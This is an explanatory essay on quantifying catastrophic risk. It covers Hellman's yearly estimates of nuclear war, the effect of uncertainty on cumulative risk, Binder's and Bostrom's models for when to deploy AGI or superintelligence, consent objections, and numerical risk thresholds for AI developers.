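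Hellman reached his estimate of 1% a year by ruling out 10% and 0.1%. A rate of 10% is too high, because the chance of the world surviving its first 66 years of deterrence without a nuclear war would then have been about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 0.1% is too low, because it implies that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before war became likely. If history is a guide, that period would include about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Hellman expects that at least one of them would end in war. This leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten, with a range from a third of 1% to 3%.

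| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Over an 85-year life | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Hellman's lower bound) | 8% | 9.5% |
| One third of 1% | 25% | 28% |
| 1% | 57% | 63% |
| 3% | 92% | 95% |

The lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people involved disagreed about that. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1 in 100. If one such crisis every 66 years were the only route to nuclear war, Kennedy's odds would imply a risk of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, and Bundy's only 0.015% a year, or 1.5% over a century.

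Hellman has good reasons for thinking Bundy's odds were too low. American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. A crew member later said that one captain ordered his torpedo armed before being persuaded to back down. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes and an invasion, unaware that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. But a single crisis is weak evidence of how often such crises happen.

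In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves counts a Soviet false alarm in 1983 as a second major crisis and estimates an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years. That is about 0.3% a year, or 25% over a century, near the bottom of Hellman's range.

The risk also varies greatly over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, but he assumes a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war in Ukraine to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is an increase from about 1.2% to 17% a year. There was no nuclear war in the next four years, but even at 17% a year the chance of avoiding one for that long was 48%, so this is only weak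 evidence against the higher figure.

### When nobody knows the rate

Somebody who is certain that the risk is 1% a year should expect a 63% chance of catastrophe in a century. If they instead think the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the chance for the coming year is still 1%, but the chance over the century is 43%, half of the 87% that a 2% yearly risk would give.

Uncertainty lowers the total risk because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the rate is low. After a century of survival, the probability of the 2% rate would have fallen from 50% to 12%, and the average yearly risk to 0.23%. Over the first ten years there is little such evidence, so uncertainty lowers the total only from 9.6% to 9.1%.

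Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction matters a great deal over long periods. At Stern's fixed 0.1% a year, humanity has almost no chance of lasting another 10,000 years. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the chance is about one in two. An analyst who treats an uncertain rate as fixed will give the distant future far too little weight.

People can also lower the yearly risk. If it stayed at 1% for 20 years and then fell to 0.1%, the total risk over a century would be 24.5% instead of 63%. If it fell from 1% by 5% of its value every year, the total would never exceed about 18%, however long humanity lasted.

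Hellman considers finding ways to reduce the risk at least as important as estimating it. In 1962 an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles because of the heightened alert. Only the pilots' discipline prevented the use of those missiles. A government can change how it arms fighters during an alert without knowing the yearly chance of war.

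### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, such as living in a world with large nuclear arsenals. A step risk comes with a transition, such as introducing a powerful new technology, and ends once the transition is complete. A slower transition doesn't in itself add to the risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

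A step can sometimes end a state risk, as when a new technology removes an older danger. People then have to decide how long to bear the yearly risk while they make the step safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) studies this choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. If the aim is for humanity to survive, waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra year raises the step's chance of success by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. With a background risk of 0.5% a year and a step risk of 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the step risk to below 19.6%.

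Binder found that taking the step could easily be a rational gamble for humanity even with a few per cent risk of catastrophe. Selfish people who care about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore lead them to take the step sooner, and would not always reduce the danger.

### Exchanging a yearly risk for a single one

Suppose humanity faces a 0.5% chance of extinction every year for the next 100 years, and could remove it by taking a single risk *x* now. If all that matters is whether humanity is still there at the end, the gamble is worthwhile when

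1 − *x* > (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 0.606

so *x* can be as high as 39%.

If every year of survival counts, the highest worthwhile risk is much lower, because a failed gamble loses all 100 years, while a catastrophe from the yearly risk usually comes after some good years. With the yearly risk, humanity survives for an average of about 79 of the 100 years. The gamble gives an average of 100 × (1 − *x*) years, so it is worthwhile only if *x* is below about 21%.

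| Period over which 0.5% a year would last | Highest one-off risk if only survival to the end counts | Highest one-off risk if expected years count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 100 years | 39% | 21% |
| 1,000 years | 99.3% | 80% |

The choice of period matters more than the choice of measure. Someone who assumes that the yearly risk would otherwise last for 1,000 years can justify an almost suicidal gamble. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that people might reduce the yearly risk long before then by safer means, and it assumes that the gamble removes the danger completely. If a risk of 0.1% a year remained afterwards, the limits for the 100-year period would fall to 33% and 17%.

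### Bostrom's case for taking a large risk

Everyone alive already faces a large yearly risk of death, because people age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs this against the risk from AI far more capable than humans. Such an AI might kill everyone, but it might also cure disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

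In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. Launching it now would increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk *x* below 97%. More generally, the condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

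where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years and left the quality of life unchanged, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, Bostrom's best waiting time is

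*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to a risk that starts at 50%.

| Fall in the risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting is pointless if research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is fast. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years once the system exists and researchers can test it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes.

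The 97% figure shows the limits of life expectancy as a measure. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of people who die. By the same calculation, it would then be better to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom agrees that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and the later models allow for this by giving extra years less and less value. The best waiting times in these models are somewhat longer, but often still involve a large risk.

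### Future generations and the right to choose

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. In an online version, he cautions that an overall judgement would need to consider other important factors.

Counting future generations can greatly change the best time to launch. People now alive have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die in each year of delay. For humanity as a whole, the loss from each year of delay is the chance of extinction that year, which is only 0.1% if Stern's figure is right. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If the aim is humanity's long-term survival, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 38 years, by which time the risk is 0.9%. Most of the people who would die during the extra 29 years might have lived much longer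 after an earlier launch, so the interests of people now alive conflict with those of future generations.

The acceptable risk also differs among people now alive. If a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left could gain expected years of life at a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 60 years left only at a risk below 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should usually prefer an earlier launch.

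The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper does not address consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also argues that most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, such as what happens to later generations. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, but asks for the informed consent of at least a solid majority.

This is a strong objection to the comparison with surgery, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life. A company or government that launched superintelligence would also risk the lives of everyone who had refused. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but the minority would still face the same risk, and people not yet born could not vote.

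In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the paper in favour of developing superintelligence quickly and forget its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex moral view, and is worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the research, but a government would have to consider the other parts before acting on the result.

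### Industrial limits applied to AI

Some writers on AI want developers to meet numerical limits on risk like those in other dangerous industries. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has compared advanced AI with nuclear plants, whose builders must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear power, the paper describes a risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 "per plant-year" and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

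The phrase "per plant-year" is misleading because a limit per plant-year would normally describe the chance that a plant kills somebody. HSE set its limits for the yearly risk to an individual, and ONR's targets for radiation doses from accidents likewise apply to "any person". If 10,000 neighbours each had a separate 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being killed by a plant, each person's risk would be a tenth of HSE's ceiling, but the plant would kill someone about every ten years.

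The difference would be much larger for an AI system that affected a billion people. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on each person's risk of death would allow an average of 100,000 deaths a year. The same limit on the chance of any fatal accident would allow only one such accident every 10,000 years on average. For a disaster that killed everyone at once, the two limits would be the same, and neither would count the future generations lost.

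AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. They take extra precautions when a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, but don't say how likely the model is to cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores describe written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires. But without a stated probability and severity of harm, outsiders can't easily tell when a company has relaxed its standards.

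Some companies also compare a new model's risk with that of their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each model were 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth successor would be nearly seven times as risky as the original.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose that developers estimate the likelihood and severity of harm and set thresholds with a safety margin. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds because estimates for new kinds of catastrophe tend to give a very broad range rather than a clear cutoff.

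### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

A common objection is that nobody can calculate the chance of something that has never happened. The record of survival doesn't settle what the yearly risk is. The chance of 66 years without nuclear war is 94% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, 52% at 1% and 13% at 3%, so all three rates are compatible with what happened. The record is even less useful for extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe it.

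Hellman replies that near misses also provide evidence. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but the aircraft's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have combined these figures with data on fuel fires in other aircraft and seen the danger before a burst tyre led to the fatal crash that month. The steps towards nuclear war are harder to count, because they depend on human decisions and no two crises are alike.

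In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) agree that the risk of nuclear war is too high but disagree about whether to put a number on it. Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, argues that people can twist numbers to support any conclusion, and that any risk of a global nuclear war is unacceptable. Hellman answers that with a number, both sides have to state how much risk they would accept, and asks whether anyone can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy with an unknown risk of failure.

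Cerf's approach is enough to justify reducing a risk when doing so is cheap and safe. It helps little when every option carries some risk of catastrophe, as in the choice between a yearly risk and a single gamble. Rough estimates can help there, but only if the range is narrow enough. In the 100-year example, an estimate of 1% to 5% for the one-off risk would be well below the 21% limit, but an estimate of 5% to 50% would not settle the choice because it includes values on both sides of the limit.

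If the range is too wide, people can look for more evidence before they decide. Bostrom models this with repeated safety tests, which a dangerous AI system usually fails. Under the best policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The tests in the model can identify the most dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.
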